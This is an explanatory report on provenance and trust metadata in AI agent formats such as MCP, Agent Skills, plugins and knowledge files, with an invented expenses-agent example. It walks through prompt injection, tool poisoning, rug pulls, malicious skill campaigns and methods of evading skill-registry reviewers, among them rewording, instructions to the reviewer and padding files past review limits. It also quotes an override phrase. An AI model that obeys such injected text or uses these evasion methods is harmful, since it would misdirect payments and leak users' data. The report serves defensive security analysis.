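# Provenance and Trust Metadata in Shared Context Formats for AI Agents

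## What agents load from others and how it can be poisoned

Provenance and trust metadata are the fields, fingerprints and signatures that publishers attach to a text so that a reader can judge where it came from and how far to rely on it. Here the reader is an AI agent, a language model inside an application that lets it act, for example by searching files, sending messages, running code or paying bills. An agent working for a particular company needs instructions, tool descriptions and facts, and it increasingly takes them from strangers, in formats that many products share. Anthropic's *Donating Agent Skills to the Agentic AI Foundation* (2026) reports that developers have published 1 million packages of instructions in just one of these formats, and that users have installed them nearly 280 million times. Because the model reads these packages, whoever writes one gains some influence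 over what the agent does. The Coalition for Secure AI (2026) pointed to critical vulnerabilities and data leaks in systems already in use.

### How text reaches the model

A language model takes in text and produces text. Without tools, it can only suggest steps for the user to carry out one by one. Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP 2026 Spec Changes* gives this chore as the reason for connecting models to outside systems. The application around the model, known as the host, makes that connection. It gives the model a list of tools, each with a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema that specifies the tool's inputs. When the model's output names a tool and provides its inputs, the host runs the tool and adds the result to the text. The model then continues from the longer text, and the loop repeats until the model produces an answer for the user.

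A model's context is all the text it receives for its next output. The host's standing instructions, the user's request, tool descriptions, opened files and tool results all appear there in a single sequence. Hosts label the parts, for instance as coming from the user or from a tool, but the labels are also text, and how much weight they carry depends on how the developer trained the model. The model has no internal equivalent of the barrier that an operating system keeps between a program and the documents it opens.

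Some of this text arrives before the user types anything. A project's general guidance file goes out with every prompt, according to Red Hat's guide for developers. Under the Agent Skills *Specification*, the host loads the name and description of every installed skill at startup, roughly 100 tokens (word fragments) per skill, and loads a skill's full instructions only when the agent activates it. Tool descriptions also arrive early, while tool results arrive as the agent works.

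The most widely used convention for tools is the Model Context Protocol (MCP). An MCP server is a program that offers tools and data, and the host opens a separate connection to each server. *Architecture* (Model Context Protocol, 2026) sets out the principle that a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or look into other servers. This isolation does much less to limit what a server can influence than what it can read, because the host gathers the text from all its servers into one context. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026) traces that text through the code of eleven frameworks for building agents, with direct use of OpenAI's interface as a baseline. Three pieces of server-written text enter the context word for word: the description of a tool, the descriptions inside its schema, and whatever the tool returns. The tool description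 has no limit on its length or restriction on its content.

### The shared formats

Anthropic introduced MCP in 2024 and later donated it to the Agentic AI Foundation, which Anthropic, Block and OpenAI founded under the Linux Foundation in 2025. The current version dates from 28 July 2026.

AGENTS.md is a plain text file that holds a software project's guidance for coding agents. The AGENTS.md project's first commit dates from August 2025, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *AGENTS.md*, and OpenAI contributed the format to the foundation when the foundation was established. More than 60,000 open-source projects use the format, which has no required fields. If the file lists test commands, an agent will try to run them, according to the AGENTS.md website.

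In the Agent Skills format, a skill is a folder that contains an instruction file named SKILL.md and often scripts. An agent loads the skill for a particular kind of task. Anthropic launched skills in October 2025, published the format as an open standard that December, and donated it to the same foundation on 22 October 2026.

Agent Plugins 1.0, from August 2026, packages skills and the settings for MCP servers in one directory, so an author can ship both to several products at once. *From Skills and Tools to Portable Agent Plugins* (Kirschner, 2026) describes a steering committee with members from Amazon, Cursor, Microsoft, OpenAI and Vercel that runs the format independently of the foundation. *Agent Plugins package your skills, tools, and more* (Hou, Wang and Blount, 2026) announces that Google is joining them.

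The Open Knowledge Format, which Google Cloud published in June 2026, carries facts such as what a metric means, how a table is laid out, and what to do in an outage. *Introducing the Open Knowledge Format* (McVeety and Hormati, 2026) describes the design as a directory of text files. Each file covers one concept and has one required field, the concept's type. A second version, published in July, added optional fields about sources and review.

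AI Catalog, still a draft, is a machine-readable list that points to agents, servers, skills and data published in other formats. Publishers can attach a separate record of identity and origin to each entry. The draft comes from an initiative under the Linux Foundation with its own steering committee. In *The Missing Layer in AI Interoperability*, Jones (2026) compares the catalog to a map.

These formats can contain or point to one another. A catalog entry can point to a plugin, the plugin can contain a skill and the address of an MCP server, and the server can fetch documents from anywhere. A user who installs one item may load text from several authors, and a provenance record attached to the outer package may not cover what the server sends later.

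### An expenses assistant

In an invented example used throughout, a company lets its staff claim expenses through an agent. The agent loads three things that its developers did not write. The first is a public skill with instructions for checking and filing a claim, downloaded from a registry (an online index of packages). The second is a knowledge file that gives the company's reimbursement rate for driving, €0.40 per kilometre. The third is an MCP server, run by an outside payments firm, with a tool for sending money.

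An employee asks for a refund for a 120-kilometre drive. The skill's description matches the request, so its full instructions enter the context. The agent follows them: it opens the knowledge file, finds the rate, works out €48 and calls the payment tool. The server's confirmation is then added to the context as text. The context now holds words from five parties: the host's developers, the employee, the author of the skill, the author of the knowledge file and the payments firm. If the employee attaches a hotel bill, the context also holds words from the hotel.

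### Four attacks

Prompt injection is text in an agent's context that makes it follow an attacker's instructions. In the indirect form, which Shaikh and Montaruli credit Greshake and colleagues with formalising, the attacker puts the text in a web page, an email or other material that the agent will fetch. In the expenses case, the hotel bill could include, in type too faint for a person to notice, an instruction to send the refund to a different account.

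Poisoning means planting false or malicious content in a source that agents will load later. For example, if somebody edits the knowledge file so that the rate reads €4.00 per kilometre, the agent pays €480 on the next 120-kilometre claim. A filter that looks for instructions finds none, and the agent makes no mistake in applying the rate in the file. If the planted content contains instructions, the poisoning is also a stored prompt injection.

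Tool poisoning puts the injected instructions in a tool's description or schema. The security firm Invariant Labs disclosed the attack in April 2025 and showed that instructions hidden in descriptions could make the applications Claude Desktop and Cursor leak data. Suppose the payments server also lists a harmless-looking currency converter, with a description that includes an instruction to copy the employee's bank details into the notes of every payment. Even if the employee never converts any currency, the description is in the context alongside those of the other tools, and it can steer how the agent uses them. The success rate depends heavily on the model, ranging from 0.4% to 49.7% across the eighteen that Shaikh and Montaruli tested.

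A rug pull is a change that makes a tool or package malicious after someone has approved it. Suppose a company's security team reviews a payments server's tool descriptions in March and finds nothing wrong. In June the server starts sending malicious descriptions instead. Nobody at the company has installed anything new, and the settings still list the server as approved.

### Where the attacker can stand

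The same malicious sentence can enter from several places, and a safeguard that works against one may do nothing about another.

An attacker's simplest option is to write a useful-looking skill or run an MCP server and wait for people to install it. Shaikh and Montaruli assume an attacker of this type, who cannot touch the user's messages, the framework's code or the model. The victim only has to install the attacker's server, whether from a package index or through a configuration file that a colleague passes on. All the information about a malicious package's origin can be accurate, including the author's name.

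An attacker who runs the registry or has broken into it can distribute an altered copy of an honest author's skill or put a familiar name on a different package. The author's own copy remains unaltered, so a careful user can compare the registry's copy with it.

A compromised maintainer is harder to catch. The attacker has taken over the account or computer of someone who legitimately issues updates, and perhaps that person's signing keys, so the malicious version arrives through the normal channel, from the expected source, with the expected metadata.

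Finally, the writer of a document that a tool fetches, such as the hotel that issued the bill, can attack the agent without publishing a skill or running a server. Package checks don't prevent this attack because the text first appears while the agent is working.

### Digests and signatures

Digests and signatures recur in nearly every proposed defence. A digest is a short fingerprint that a hash function computes from data. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a file of any size into 64 hexadecimal digits, and changing one character of the file produces a quite different result. The draft specification of AI Catalog requires software that reads a catalog to reject digests from any function whose output is shorter than SHA-256's. A user who stored the digest of the skill in March can compute it again in June and compare the two. A digest kept for this purpose is called a pin. The comparison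 is worthless if the attacker could replace the stored digest along with the file. A signature also links the data to a key. The signer computes it from the data with a private key, and anyone who has the matching public key can check that the private key signed exactly this data. The check doesn't show whose key it is or whether that person still has sole control of it.

### Five questions about a piece of context

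A host, or the person who sets it up, might want metadata to help with five questions about any text before the agent loads it:

1. Who made it?
2. Has it changed since a given moment?
3. What did its maker work from?
4. Is it true, or, if it is a set of instructions or a tool, is it safe?
5. May it give the agent instructions?

Format designers have drawn up similar lists. McVeety and Hormati (2026), in *Open Knowledge format v0.2 tackles agentic trust*, want a reader to be able to establish what a piece of knowledge came from, how much to trust it, whether it is still true, whether it is the current version, and whether the agent produced a reported number in the approved way. Jones asks who published an item, whether anyone has signed it and whether it has changed since review. Both cover the first four matters on the earlier list in some form, but neither covers the fifth, which prompt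 injection depends on.

A good answer to one question about a file does not answer the others. Suppose the finance department signs a knowledge file in which a clerk has typed the drivers' rate as €0.04 instead of €0.40. The signature is genuine, the digest matches and the file cites the real travel policy as its source, but every driver receives a tenth of what the company owes. Or suppose the file was right when it was published and the company raised the rate in January. The digest still matches because the file has not changed, but the rate in it is out of date. Pinning a skill that was malicious from the start guarantees that the agent keeps loading the same malicious skill. A skill by an unknown author may be safe, and someone can find that out by reading it through, without learning who wrote it.

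The questions also differ in who or what can settle them. Software can compare two digests instantly and check a signature almost as fast, but tying the key to a real company takes outside evidence. Somebody must look at the policy to confirm a reimbursement rate, so McVeety and Hormati keep the record of who wrote a file separate from the record of who verified it. Much of the information in these formats is also self-declared, and readers have no way to check it. For instance, the example author field in the Agent Skills specification is optional free text, so anyone could enter the name of a well-known firm.

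The fifth question, authority, differs from the others because it calls for a decision about how the agent should use a text, and no fact about the text's history makes that decision. A sentence allowing payments under €50 without approval is a reasonable rule in the company's own settings, but the same sentence in a hotel bill is an attack. Knowing the source helps only if someone has specified what each source may do. AGENTS.md has a rough rule of this sort: the file closest to the code in question overrides more distant ones, and what the user types overrides them all. Kirschner leaves the equivalent choices for plugins, such as permissions and approval, to each client application. In the expenses case, a sensible rule would let the agent take the one number it needs from the knowledge file but no instructions, even when the finance department's signature on the file is valid.

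## What skill and plugin packages record about their origin

When the company in the expenses example picks a public skill, it can base its choice on the package and the information the registry displays with it. The package formats call for very little information from authors about a package's origin.

### The fields in a skill

A SKILL.md file opens with a block of named fields, called the frontmatter, followed by instructions in ordinary text. The Agent Skills specification requires two fields, a name and a description. The name can have at most 64 characters and must match the folder's name. The description can have up to 1,024 characters and covers what the skill does and when an agent should use it. Four more fields are optional: a license, a note on compatibility, an experimental list of tools approved in advance, and a map named "metadata" in which authors can put any keys and values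 they like. The free-text author field and the version number in the specification's example are both keys in this map, and neither has a defined meaning. The specification has no field for a signature, a digest, a source address or a date.

The project's validator checks that the frontmatter is well formed and follows the naming rules, but it doesn't verify the author. Registries can have the same gap. Google's agent registry also stores authors and versions as custom tags, according to Google Cloud's *Frontmatter*.

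A skill's name doesn't reliably show who published it either. *Agent Skill Supply Chain Risks*, ramimac.me's catalogue of 19 ways to attack through a skill, points out that skill names have no namespace (a prefix identifying the publisher), so two people can use the same name. Anyone can also describe a skill as "verified" or "official" unless the marketplace forbids it.

The list of approved tools concerns authority more than origin. It lets a downloaded file's author propose that certain tools, such as shell commands beginning with "git", run without the user's approval. It doesn't block tools left off the list. SafeDep's *Agent Skills Threat Model* lists the field as a threat for that reason, though some hosts don't support it.

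AGENTS.md has no frontmatter and defines no metadata, so anyone who wants to know who wrote a line has to check the history of the project's repository. Git, the usual system, records each saved change with an author's name, a date and a digest that depends on the content and all earlier changes. This record is much fuller than a skill's author field because it covers every line and shows what each change replaced. But the author's name comes from a setting on that person's own computer, and the history is lost when someone copies only the file elsewhere. SafeDep also describes skills that write into AGENTS.md so their instructions persist in later sessions. If the user then saves the altered file to the repository along with other work, the history lists the user as the author of the attacker's sentence.

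### What a plugin leaves out

A minimal package under Agent Plugins 1.0.0 has a manifest, plugin.json, that contains only an identifier for the specification version and the plugin's name. An author can add a version, a description, a homepage, a source repository, a license and an author entry with a name, email address and web address. Hosts check only the data types of these optional fields. The specification forbids hosts to reject a plugin merely because the repository field doesn't contain a web address or the author's email field doesn't contain an email address.

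The rules about file paths are much stricter. A path to a file in the package must start with "./", and once the host has followed any links, the file must still lie inside the plugin's folder. If a "skill" in the plugin is a link to a private file elsewhere on the disk, the host must skip it. These rules stop a package from presenting outside files as its own, but they do not confine the programs that the plugin starts or specify exactly what those programs are. The file that configures MCP servers can name a program for the host to find on the user's machine, or give the address of a remote server. One example in the specification starts a server with npx, a command that can download a package from the JavaScript registry npm and run it. A remote address must use an encrypted connection, which helps the host confirm that it has reached the right domain. No field records the tool descriptions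 that the plugin's author saw on the remote server, so a host cannot tell from the package whether they have since changed.

Version 1 deliberately omits trust and provenance verification, along with installation, distribution, permissions and sandboxing. Hou and colleagues defend the omission by arguing that a code editor, a command-line tool and a managed company platform have different obligations to their users and need different rules for installation and approval. Kirschner likewise leaves publisher identity, provenance and signatures to each client, and requires any new feature to meet a concrete need shared by several clients, with evidence that they will all give it the same meaning.

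This argument is persuasive against common installation rules but less so against a common record. Two hosts with different rules for plugins from unknown publishers could still read the same signature over the same files, just as they now read the same name field. Without a shared place for signatures, each host has to invent one. Doing so in the manifest is awkward, because hosts must ignore any top-level field that the specification does not list, and an extension field works only in hosts that implement it. A registry or catalog can hold the signature outside the package, as the AI Catalog draft allows, but someone who shares the folder with a colleague may not include the signature.

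OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, criticizes skill registries in *AST02 — Supply Chain Compromise* (2026) for lacking the provenance controls of npm and PyPI, the Python registry. It suggests keeping signature data in a skill's metadata map until the formats offer a proper field. The document does not mention Agent Plugins.

### What reached users of ClawHub

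ClawHub is the public marketplace for OpenClaw, an agent that typically runs on a user's own computer with wide access to files and accounts. In early 2026, according to OWASP, publishing there required only a SKILL.md file and a GitHub account at least a week old. Koi's *ClawHavoc 341 malicious clawedbot skills found by the bot they were targeting* (2026) reports that the security firm audited all 2,857 skills then on the site and found 341 malicious ones, about 12%. Koi attributed 335 of them to what looked like a single campaign, which it named ClawHavoc.

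The campaign's skills had names such as "solana-wallet-tracker" and professional-looking documentation. Under "Prerequisites", the documentation listed a helper program for the user to install first. On Windows this was a password-protected archive, which automated virus scanners cannot open. On a Mac it was a terminal command that downloaded Atomic Stealer, a program that collects passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets. Another 29 skills in the campaign used ClawHub's own name or misspellings of it. The skill folder held only directions to the malware, so the attackers could replace the malware without changing the skill.

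As the marketplace grew, Koi kept scanning, and by 16 February it had found 824 malicious skills among more than 10,700. That was up from 341 in its first count, though the share had fallen to below 8%. OWASP's *Agentic Skills Top 10* (2026) gives a later total of 1,184 for the campaign, from 12 publisher accounts. Koi sells protection against such packages and so benefits from reporting large numbers, but it published the names of the first 341 skills and digests of the malware, so others could check that count.

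So few accounts published so many skills that verifying publishers' identities might have helped contain the attack, although it would not have identified the first skill as malicious. Once someone reported that skill, the registry could have removed everything from the same publisher at once, and the attackers would have needed new verified identities to return.

ClawHub responded by adding VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus engines, and its own reviewer, ClawScan. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research group, studied the marketplace from February to May 2026 and still found five malicious skills that ClawHub had not blocked. One, "money-radar", posed as a financial adviser. Before answering any question, it fetched a list of about 60 products from its publisher's server and told the agent to always use the referral links in it. The publisher could change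 the advice at any time without updating the package. Unit 42 recommends that organisations verify the publisher's provenance and audit the files line by line. Verifying money-radar's publisher would have correctly identified who published the skill without revealing that its advice was rigged, whereas a reader of the files would have seen the instruction to use the links.

### Vulnerable skills and malicious skills

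Some figures are much higher than Koi's, usually because they count weaknesses. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected 42,447 skills in December 2025 from skills.rest and skillsmp.com, two sites that index public repositories. It analysed the 31,132 that remained after removing duplicates, very short skills, skills in other languages and dead links, and reported at least one vulnerability in 26.1% of them.

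The word "vulnerability" covers three things: code written to harm the user, careless code that an attacker could exploit, and patterns that are merely risky, such as access to more files than the task needs. The researchers state that their detector cannot reliably separate the three. A skill that installs a library without fixing its version counts as vulnerable, and a legitimate tool for testing a network's defences may count too. Among security tools, 67.4% of skills were classed as vulnerable. On 200 hand-labelled skills, 86.7% of the detector's positive results were correct, and it found 82.5% of the vulnerable skills. These error rates apply to vulnerability in the broad sense and do not show how many skill authors meant harm. The most severe patterns, which the researchers consider strong signs of malice, appeared in 5.2% of skills.

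Another team ran suspect skills and confirmed far fewer attacks than even that lower figure. In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) gathered 98,380 skills from the same two sites in January 2026. They used pattern matching, and a language model to read the instructions, to narrow these to 4,287 suspects. They ran each suspect in an isolated container stocked with fake passwords and keys and watched whether it sent them anywhere, contacted undocumented addresses or unpacked hidden code. Of the suspects, 762 behaved in ways that warranted review. Two researchers independently reviewed each of these and confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16% of the whole collection. The registries removed all 157.

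The true number is probably higher. The team rechecked 413 of the 4,130 suspects it had not confirmed and classed 1.9% as missed attacks. At that rate, the whole group would contain nearly 80 more. Most of the others in the sample contained triggers that had not fired during the 60-second test, and nobody confirmed what they would have done. The team also did not run the 94,093 skills that matched no pattern.

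Of the weaknesses in the 157 malicious skills, 84.2% were in the SKILL.md file rather than the accompanying code. A single actor produced 54.1% of the skills, using a template to impersonate known brands. Of the 157, 115 had functions that readers could not have inferred from the public description. One called "math-calculator" opened a connection that gave the attacker control of the user's machine. A later study, *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026), found the same kind of disguise in 82 of 131 confirmed malicious skills, 34 of which hid the attack in an installation step.

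The 0.16% figure and ClawHub's 12% can both be correct, but neither is a rate for skills in general. The two index sites crawl public repositories, most of them by people who weren't trying to reach strangers, whereas ClawHub accepted uploads directly and had a campaign in progress.

### Attacks made only of words

An attacker who controls only the text of a SKILL.md file can still influence which skill an agent loads. Saha, Faghih and Feizi (2026) tested this in *Under the Hood of SKILL.md* when a registry ranks search results, when an agent chooses between skills, and when a registry reviews a submission. They started from 100 popular ClawHub skills for email, travel, tax, health and prompt writing, and left all code unchanged.

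Registries often rank skills with an embedding model, which turns a text into a long list of numbers so that texts on similar subjects get similar lists. The researchers appended about 20 tokens to each skill to bring its list closer to that of a target search such as "travel". They built the added text in steps, using a small language model to generate possible continuations and keeping the four that raised the similarity most at each step. The added text is incoherent (one example includes "Country Flag"), but in tests on an OpenAI embedding model, the altered skill scored higher than the original in 86% of cases. It reached the top ten in 80% of cases when ranked against the 20 leading skills in its category.

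A registry can also count popularity. The researchers imitated ClawHub's ranking with this score:

score = word match + embedding similarity + 0.08 × log(1 + downloads)

Because of the logarithm, each additional download counts for less, so going from 0 to 9 downloads adds as much as going from 99 to 999. Altered skills with an average download count beat the baseline in 74% of cases. Against newly published skills, altered versions with no downloads won 94% of the time at launch and 40% an hour later, when the genuine skills had gained some downloads.

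For the second test, the researchers gave an agent a task and two versions of the same suitable skill. One version had an extra sentence in its description that exaggerated the skill's abilities, told the agent to prefer it, claimed recent maintenance, or claimed that it was secure and trustworthy. Over 2,000 trials with each of four models, the agents picked the version with the extra sentence 77.6% of the time on average, compared with the 50% expected if they had no preference. Part of the effect may come from the description being longer, since the other version was always unmodified. All four kinds of sentence raised the selection rate, including the unsupported claim of trustworthiness. A self-declared trust statement can therefore be harmful as well as uninformative, because the agent may act on it.

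The third test used a local copy of ClawHub's review process, which combined rule-based checks, a language model reviewer and VirusTotal. The researchers took 47 skills that passed all three checks and made two malicious versions of each, such as an email skill that obeys any message from a certain sender. They disguised the added instruction in four ways. ClawHub's policy, as they modelled it, blocks skills with a "malicious" verdict and leaves "suspicious" ones available with a warning.

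| How the attacker wrote the instruction | Share not blocked |
|---|---|
| Plainly, with no disguise | about 32% |
| With a request that the reviewer ignore its criteria | 36.5% |
| Reworded in harmless business language | 73.9% |
| Split into items on a checklist for finishing the task | 66.3% |
| Placed after the first 10,000 characters | 100% |

The last trick worked because the reviewing model received only the beginning of a long file, and 87.1% of these versions were rated entirely clean. Attackers had already used a similar trick. One of Unit 42's five skills contained 22 megabytes of filler, enough to exceed the scanners' size limits. A registry can fix this by reviewing the whole file. Rewording is harder to fix, since an honest skill may also need an instruction to forward invoices to an outside address. Saha and colleagues ran everything on their own machines, so ClawHub's live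 system may have behaved differently.

### What scanners catch, and how often they are wrong

A stricter registry could also block suspicious skills, but it would then block many harmless ones. In *Skills are the new npm install, so we scanned ours*, Alfred and Bob (2026) ran NVIDIA's open-source scanner SkillSpector, without its optional language-model mode, on 107 skills, plugins and sets of configuration files that their company uses or might install. They read all 276 findings that the scanner rated high or critical and found nothing malicious. Seven were accurate warnings about loose settings or outdated practices, and the other 269 were false alarms. For instance, the scanner flagged uninstall instructions and skills that quote the phrase "ignore previous instructions" to teach an agent to resist it.

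If set to stop any package with a high or critical finding, the scanner would have blocked 41 of the 107 harmless packages, or 38%. It also blocked nine of ten malicious skills written as a test. These rates come from one small company, and with only ten planted skills, the true catch rate could be between about 55% and nearly 100%. They are still good enough to show how the rarity of malicious skills affects the chance that a flagged package is malicious.

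Let p be the share of skills that are malicious, s the share of malicious skills that the scanner blocks, and f the share of harmless ones that it blocks. The chance that a blocked skill is malicious is then

s × p / (s × p + f × (1 − p)).

If 0.16% of 100,000 skills are malicious, the rate confirmed by Liu, Chen and colleagues, the scanner blocks 144 of the 160 malicious skills and about 38,260 of the 99,840 harmless ones. Only about one blocked skill in 267 is then malicious. If 12% are malicious, as Koi first found on ClawHub, the scanner blocks 10,800 malicious skills and about 33,700 harmless ones, so about three in four blocked skills are still harmless. For at least half of the blocked skills to be malicious at the lower rate, the scanner would have to block no more than about 0.14% of harmless skills. The same problem occurred in practice in the behavioural study, which had 27 suspects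 for every skill confirmed as malicious.

A pass is more reliable than an alarm. In the first calculation, 16 of the roughly 61,600 skills that pass the scan are malicious, about one-sixth of the rate before the scan. Attackers can undo this improvement by testing their skills against the scanner before publishing, which is easy when the scanner is open source. OWASP reports that researchers at the security firm Trail of Bits got past all the marketplace scanners they tried in under an hour. A scan result is therefore useful for deciding what a person should read first, but it is a poor basis for a "safe" badge in a registry.

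### Inferring copies where nobody recorded them

Skills have no standard field for their source, so a registry's operators cannot tell from a package whether its author wrote the skill or copied it. Copying a skill also copies any security flaw or hidden instruction in it, so someone who finds one of these needs to find the other copies. In *SkillTrace*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) try to reconstruct the missing record by comparing packages.

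SkillTrace compares two skills' wording, their code and commands, and the way they operate. For wording and for code, it divides the number of distinct tokens that the two skills share by the number that appear in either. To compare how the skills operate, it uses a language model to reduce each one to a graph of its steps, the conditions that start it, and the tools and files it uses, then compares the graphs with ordinary software. The graph comparison catches copies whose author has rewritten all the text, because a working copy usually keeps the procedure.

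Skills that do the same job resemble one another even when they are written independently. To account for this, the researchers measured the similarity of independently written skills with the same function and set each threshold so that 5% of those pairs exceed it. SkillTrace refers a pair to a human reviewer if at least one comparison exceeds its threshold. The threshold for wording is 0.172. If two skills contain 300 distinct words between them and share 60, their similarity is 0.20, or 1.16 times the threshold, so the pair is referred.

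A test of SkillTrace used 820 copies, most of them altered, and 751 pairs or controls without copying. SkillTrace found 88.3% of the copies, and 91.4% of the pairs it flagged were real copies. It scores a random copy higher than a random independent pair with a probability of 0.938. It caught every copy with changed metadata, 78% of those that a language model had completely rewritten, and 72% of those ported to a different form. Because any of the three comparisons can raise a flag, the false-positive rate on independent skills is 10%, double the rate of each comparison alone.

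At the scale of a registry, 10% is far too much. The researchers audited 36,446 public skills, which form some 664 million pairs. They first narrowed these to 204,386 pairs with substantial shared text or code. They didn't use the operational graph for this selection because unrelated skills of a common type often have the same steps. SkillTrace and a simpler comparison of whole packages flagged the same 43,581 pairs, and SkillTrace alone flagged 3,030 more. Of the 50 most popular skills on one marketplace, 49 had at least one likely copy.

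A match is evidence that two skills share material, but it cannot show who copied whom, because word overlap is the same in both directions. Both skills may also derive from a public template. Chen and colleagues make no claim about ownership or intent, and they did not test SkillTrace against authors who deliberately try to evade it. If an attacker republished the company's expenses skill with one extra instruction, SkillTrace would very likely link the two packages, just as it would link an honest adaptation. A reviewer could then compare them and find the added line.

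### The controls that OWASP recommends

OWASP's list recommends replacing much of this guesswork with records made at publication. It rates two of its ten risks as critical, malicious skills and supply-chain compromise, and it treats every descriptive field, including the author and any declared risk level, as an attacker-controlled string. Its main remedy is to tie each skill to a verified signing identity. The signature should cover SKILL.md and every other declared file, since otherwise an attacker could replace a script without changing the signed instructions. OWASP also wants registries to keep a public log of each publication, update and deletion, and hosts to check for revoked keys, versions and publishers when they load a skill.

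The formats do not yet reflect this advice. OWASP's sample of a secure skill has top-level fields for publisher, signature and permissions, but the Agent Skills specification defines none of them.

OWASP also recommends pinning by digest, and the pins have to cover whatever a skill downloads. In SafeDep's example, a skill includes a harmless script that depends on the package "halo4" without specifying a version. A reviewer finds nothing wrong, but the attacker later publishes a malicious version of "halo4", and the next time the agent runs the script, it automatically downloads that version. The digest of the skill folder still matches, so only a pin on the dependency would have prevented the change.

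Signatures and pins don't protect against a skill like "money-radar", because its publisher can sign it and never needs to change its files. For such cases, OWASP recommends that each skill declare which files, network addresses and commands it needs, and that the host enforce the declaration while the skill runs. The declaration would then at least list the publisher's server, and a reviewer could ask why a financial-advice skill has to contact it before every answer.

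Companies can follow one of the recommendations, keeping an internal collection of approved skills, without waiting for a new format. In the expenses case, somebody on the security team would read the public skill, pin the versions of its dependencies, store a copy and its digest, and require a colleague's approval for each update. The agent would load skills only from that collection. The name in the author field would no longer matter much, because the company would be vouching for the copy.

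## Source and review fields in knowledge files

A reviewer can often spot a malicious skill by reading it, but to check a reimbursement rate in a knowledge file, they have to compare it with the company's policy. The Open Knowledge Format helps with this through fields that the skill and plugin formats lack. These fields record the writer's sources, who checked the file and when it is due for another check.

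The format calls a directory of such files a bundle. The files are in markdown, plain text with simple marks for headings and links. Each file's path serves as its identifier, so anyone who can replace the file at "rates/driving.md" can replace the company's driving rate. Each file opens with frontmatter, as a skill does. The required "type" field accepts any non-empty text, such as "Policy" or "Metric". PPC Land, a trade site for online marketers, notes that software must not reject a bundle because of missing fields, unfamiliar types or broken links. A file with no information about its origin is therefore valid.

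McVeety and Hormati added the review fields in version 0.2 because they expect agents to write the most valuable bundles continuously, for other agents to read. Readers know whom to hold accountable for an error in a colleague's wiki page, but not for one in a page that an agent wrote overnight.

### The frontmatter of the rate file

In the expenses example, suppose an agent drafts the rate file from the company's travel policy, and a finance manager named Keller checks the draft. Under version 0.2, the file could look like this:

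```
---
type: Policy
title: Reimbursement rate for driving
status: stable
generated: { by: policy_agent/1.0, at: 2026-09-14T10:00:00Z }
verified:
  - { by: human:keller, at: 2026-09-15T09:00:00Z }
stale_after: 2026-12-31
sources:
  - id: travel-policy
    resource: policies/travel-policy.md
    title: Staff travel policy 2026
    author: human:finance_team
    usage_count: 310
    last_modified: 2026-01-08
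---
Staff receive €0.40 per kilometre.[^travel-policy]

[^travel-policy]: Staff travel policy 2026
```

The "sources" field lists the material behind the file. An entry can point to a web page, another file in the bundle, or something as broad as all the queries in a project. It can also include the source's author, how often people use the source, and when it last changed. The footnote links one claim to one source, so Keller doesn't have to guess which document contains the rate.

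"Generated" records who produced the text and when its content last changed meaningfully, while "verified" lists later confirmations. In both fields, people's names start with "human:", names of automated jobs start with "process:", and agents are identified by product and version. "Status" can be draft, stable or deprecated, and a file without a status counts as stable. "Stale_after" is the date after which someone should check the content again before using it.

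Software reading the file derives one of three trust tiers from "verified":

- With no entries, the file is unverified.
- With entries only from agents or automated jobs, it is machine-confirmed.
- With at least one entry that begins with "human:", it is human-reviewed.

The rate file counts as human-reviewed because of Keller's entry. This rule applies even if the person did not review the current text. docs.rs' *okf 0.2.0*, the documentation of an independent tool for the format, gives an example in which the tool lists a revenue calculation as human-reviewed, although the person checked it on 25 June and an agent last changed it on 28 June. docs.rs' *okf 0.2.5* describes a later release, in which a command for merging two files also merges their lists of confirmations. If someone merges a reviewed file with an unreviewed one, the whole result counts as human-reviewed.

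Version 0.3, the current version of the format, appeared on 18 November 2026. McVeety and Hormati (2026) address this weakness in *Introducing OKF v0.3*, promising trust tiers that stay up to date as agents make edits. "Type" remains the only required field, and existing bundles still work.

### Why the format has no trust score

McVeety and Hormati decided against having publishers combine these fields into a single score, such as 87 out of 100. They considered such a score subjective, not transferable between readers, and out of date as soon as someone writes it down. Each reader can instead weigh the recorded facts for its own purpose. A program that pays refunds might accept only human-reviewed files that have not passed their "stale_after" date, whereas an assistant that helps staff estimate trip costs could be less strict.

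This is a sensible choice, but the recorded facts are self-declared, just as a score would be. An attacker can enter a usage count of 50,000 as easily as a score of 100. Readers can check the count only if they have access to the system that produced it.

According to PPC Land, Google also describes the tiers as advisory, not as access control. They would be unsafe for that purpose because anyone who can edit a file can put it in the highest tier. A company that wants to control access has to do so elsewhere, such as in Google's Knowledge Catalog. *Google turns a 9-concept OKF bundle into 17 access-controlled catalog entries* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google Cloud's permission system determines which agent can read which catalog entry. These permissions limit who sees the driving rate but do not affect whether it is correct. The catalog's search also cannot filter on "verified" or "sources",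 so software that needs only human-reviewed files has to fetch the full records and sort them itself.

### Attested Computation

Even with a correct rate file, the agent can get a refund wrong by using a formula of its own. Version 0.2 introduced a type of file for this problem, called Attested Computation. It contains an approved calculation and a way to check that the agent really ran it. Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Open Knowledge Format Adds Five Trust Signals* reproduces Google's example, a database query for a company's annual revenue. A version for the expenses assistant would work as follows:

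1. The file contains the approved calculation, kilometres × 0.40, and specifies that it runs in the programming language Python.
2. The "parameters" field lists the values that the agent may supply, in this case only the number of kilometres. The agent must not edit the calculation.
3. The "executor" field points to instructions for running the calculation. It also lists what each run must return as a receipt, such as a job number, the code that ran and the result.
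4. The "attester" field points to an ordinary program, with no language model in it, that inspects the receipt and accepts or rejects the run.

For the 120-kilometre drive, the receipt contains the approved code and a result of €48, and the attester accepts it. If hidden text in the hotel bill causes the agent to add a €200 "fuel supplement" to the formula, the code in the receipt no longer matches the approved code, and the attester rejects the run. This stops the payment only if the host blocks amounts that the attester has not accepted. The format defines only the files, so whoever builds the host has to run the calculation and enforce the verdict.

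The attester compares a run with the approved calculation, so it can't detect a change to the calculation itself. If an attacker replaces 0.40 with 4.00 in the file, the agent runs the code exactly as written, and the attester accepts a refund of €480. It also accepts 1,200 kilometres in place of 120 unless it has a separate record of the distance.

In the mileage calculator that *okf 0.2.5* uses as an example, the rate is an optional parameter with a default of 0.67 per mile. An agent could enter 6.70 and still run the approved code, so the attester would also have to check parameters such as the rate.

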